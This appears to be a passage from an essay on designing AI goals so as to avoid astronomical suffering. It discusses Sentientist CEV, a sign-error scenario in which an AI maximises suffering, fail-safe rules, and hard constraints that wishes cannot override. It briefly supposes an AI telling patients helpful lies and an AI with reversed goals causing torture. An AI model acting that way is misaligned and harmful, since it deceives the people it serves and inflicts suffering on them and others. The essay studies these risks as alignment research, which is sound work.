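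Moret also thinks animals and digital minds are more likely than humans to suffer on an astronomical scale, partly because software is easy to copy. Wild animals reproduce without supervision, whereas suffering people would resist or stop having children. It is also harder to tell whether a mind unlike ours is suffering. Ordinary CEV protects such minds only as far as humans care about them, but Sentientist CEV counts their own wishes as soon as they exist. Because they would want above all to escape their suffering, Moret expects the AI to stop it almost every time.

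That protection would sometimes come too late. A digital mind might exist for only a second, in agony, and be gone before the AI had counted its wishes.

Moret also assumes that no desire is stronger than the desire to escape intense suffering. If Shulman is right about engineered bliss, the desire to remain in it might be just as strong. Suppose a future had 99 blissful minds for every tortured one, and nobody could end the torture without ending the bliss. Counting everyone's wishes equally could then favour letting the torture continue. Sentientist CEV would give the victims a say, but it wouldn't settle how much their suffering counts against other beings' happiness.

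If a tiny mind needs a millionth of the resources a human needs, the resources that support one human could support a million tiny minds. Giving each mind an equal say might leave little for humans, while giving small minds less weight would again rely on the designers' judgement about whose suffering matters.

Yudkowsky has objected that extrapolated animals might want things we would hate, and that including them would be unfair to people who don't care about animals. Moret grants that predators' violent impulses might influence the result, but expects their victims' opposition to count for far more. On fairness, he notes that Yudkowsky would include young children and people who have never heard of AI, even though they, like animals, have no power over the decision.

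Moret stops short of recommending that anyone try to build such an AI. Powerful people who prefer ordinary CEV might react so badly that animals ended up worse off. The AI would also value digital minds, so it would have more reason to create them than an AI with less admirable goals. It might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering.

### When the goal is reversed

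Moret also considers an accident in which a sign error makes the AI maximise the opposite of what all sentient beings want.

The same sign error would turn a penalty on suffering into a reward. If the intended goal is H − kS, where H is happiness and S is suffering, the reversed goal is kS − H. An AI pursuing it would produce as much suffering and as little happiness as it could. This happens whether k is 1 or 1,000, so a goal that weighs the two equally is no safer. If the intended goal were happiness alone, the reversed AI would only try to prevent happiness, and an empty world would meet that goal.

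Yudkowsky has proposed that designers keep an AI's design far from any that would produce a fate worse than extinction. He calls this principle separation from hyperexistential risk. By this principle, putting an explicit measure of suffering into an AI's goal is dangerous, even as something to avoid.

The drawback of leaving the measure out is that the AI won't try to prevent suffering. Suppose a penalty for suffering would prevent 10 units of it if the AI worked, but create a million if the penalty's sign were reversed. The penalty would do more harm than good on average if the chance of reversal were above about 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows the real chance, and engineers might be able to make it very small by testing for this error.

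Gloor's fail-safe proposal has a similar purpose. Most alignment work is meant to make success more likely, whereas fail-safe measures are meant to make failures less bad. One such measure might be a rule against creating new minds without permission. The rule doesn't mention suffering, so an AI with the rule reversed would have a reason to create minds but not to torture them. The rule wouldn't protect minds that already exist, but both symmetrists and suffering-focused people could accept it as a temporary precaution.

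### A limit that wishes can't override

Kazeev and Phan's June 2026 paper explains how a fixed limit could work, although it isn't about suffering. In their scheme, an AI's objective is to be competent at solving people's problems, while accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints that rule out some ways of pursuing that objective. The AI never weighs a constraint against the objective. If it did, it would learn to tell lies that helped people, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients kept taking it.

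A limit on extreme suffering would work the same way. If the AI only weighed torture against happiness, enough happiness could always justify it. A constraint would forbid torture even if the AI concluded that idealised people would accept the trade.

Kazeev and Phan probably would not add this limit to their list, because they want each constraint to rest on something other than people's preferences, as accuracy rests on the facts. Whether a mind is in agony may be a fact, but that kind of fact doesn't settle whether a trillion happy lives could make up for the agony. By their test, disagreement about the exchange rate between happiness and suffering seems legitimate, so an AI should present a range of reasonable views on it. A limit on suffering would need a different defence, perhaps as insurance or because almost everyone agrees that torture is terrible.

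Their objection to relying on CEV is still a good argument for some limit. They point out that people can already test whether an AI is accurate and competent, which any extrapolation requires. But nobody can test its account of what humanity would want after a million years of thought. In the example with the two projects, if an AI concluded that k is 1, nobody could tell whether it was right or had made a mistake.

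The limit also has to specify whether the AI must not cause extreme suffering or must not allow it. Kazeev and Phan observe that an AI can always avoid lying by refusing to answer. Similarly, it can usually avoid causing torture by doing nothing. But if it must not allow torture, doing nothing may break the rule. It might have to prevent all the extreme suffering it can before doing anything else, which amounts to giving that suffering lexical priority. Symmetrists would object to this stronger rule. Many suffering-focused people would object to a rule only against causing extreme suffering, because the AI could stand by while others tortured billions.

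Either version needs a tolerance for risk, since almost every action has some tiny chance of leading to agony. Setting the tolerance for each action separately isn't enough, because an AI that accepted a one-in-a-million chance each time could cause about 1,000 cases of agony over a billion actions. A cap on the total risk would prevent that, but the designers would have to choose the cap, and a low one could rule out settling space.

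They would also have to decide whether anyone could remove the limit. If it were permanent, people who correctly concluded on reflection that it was too strict could never change it. If the AI could remove it whenever idealised people would approve, the limit would give no protection against bad extrapolation. Human overseers could be allowed to lift it, so that people could postpone irreversible steps while they went on thinking. But those overseers would decide using the values they had at the time, before the reflection that CEV was supposed to supply.
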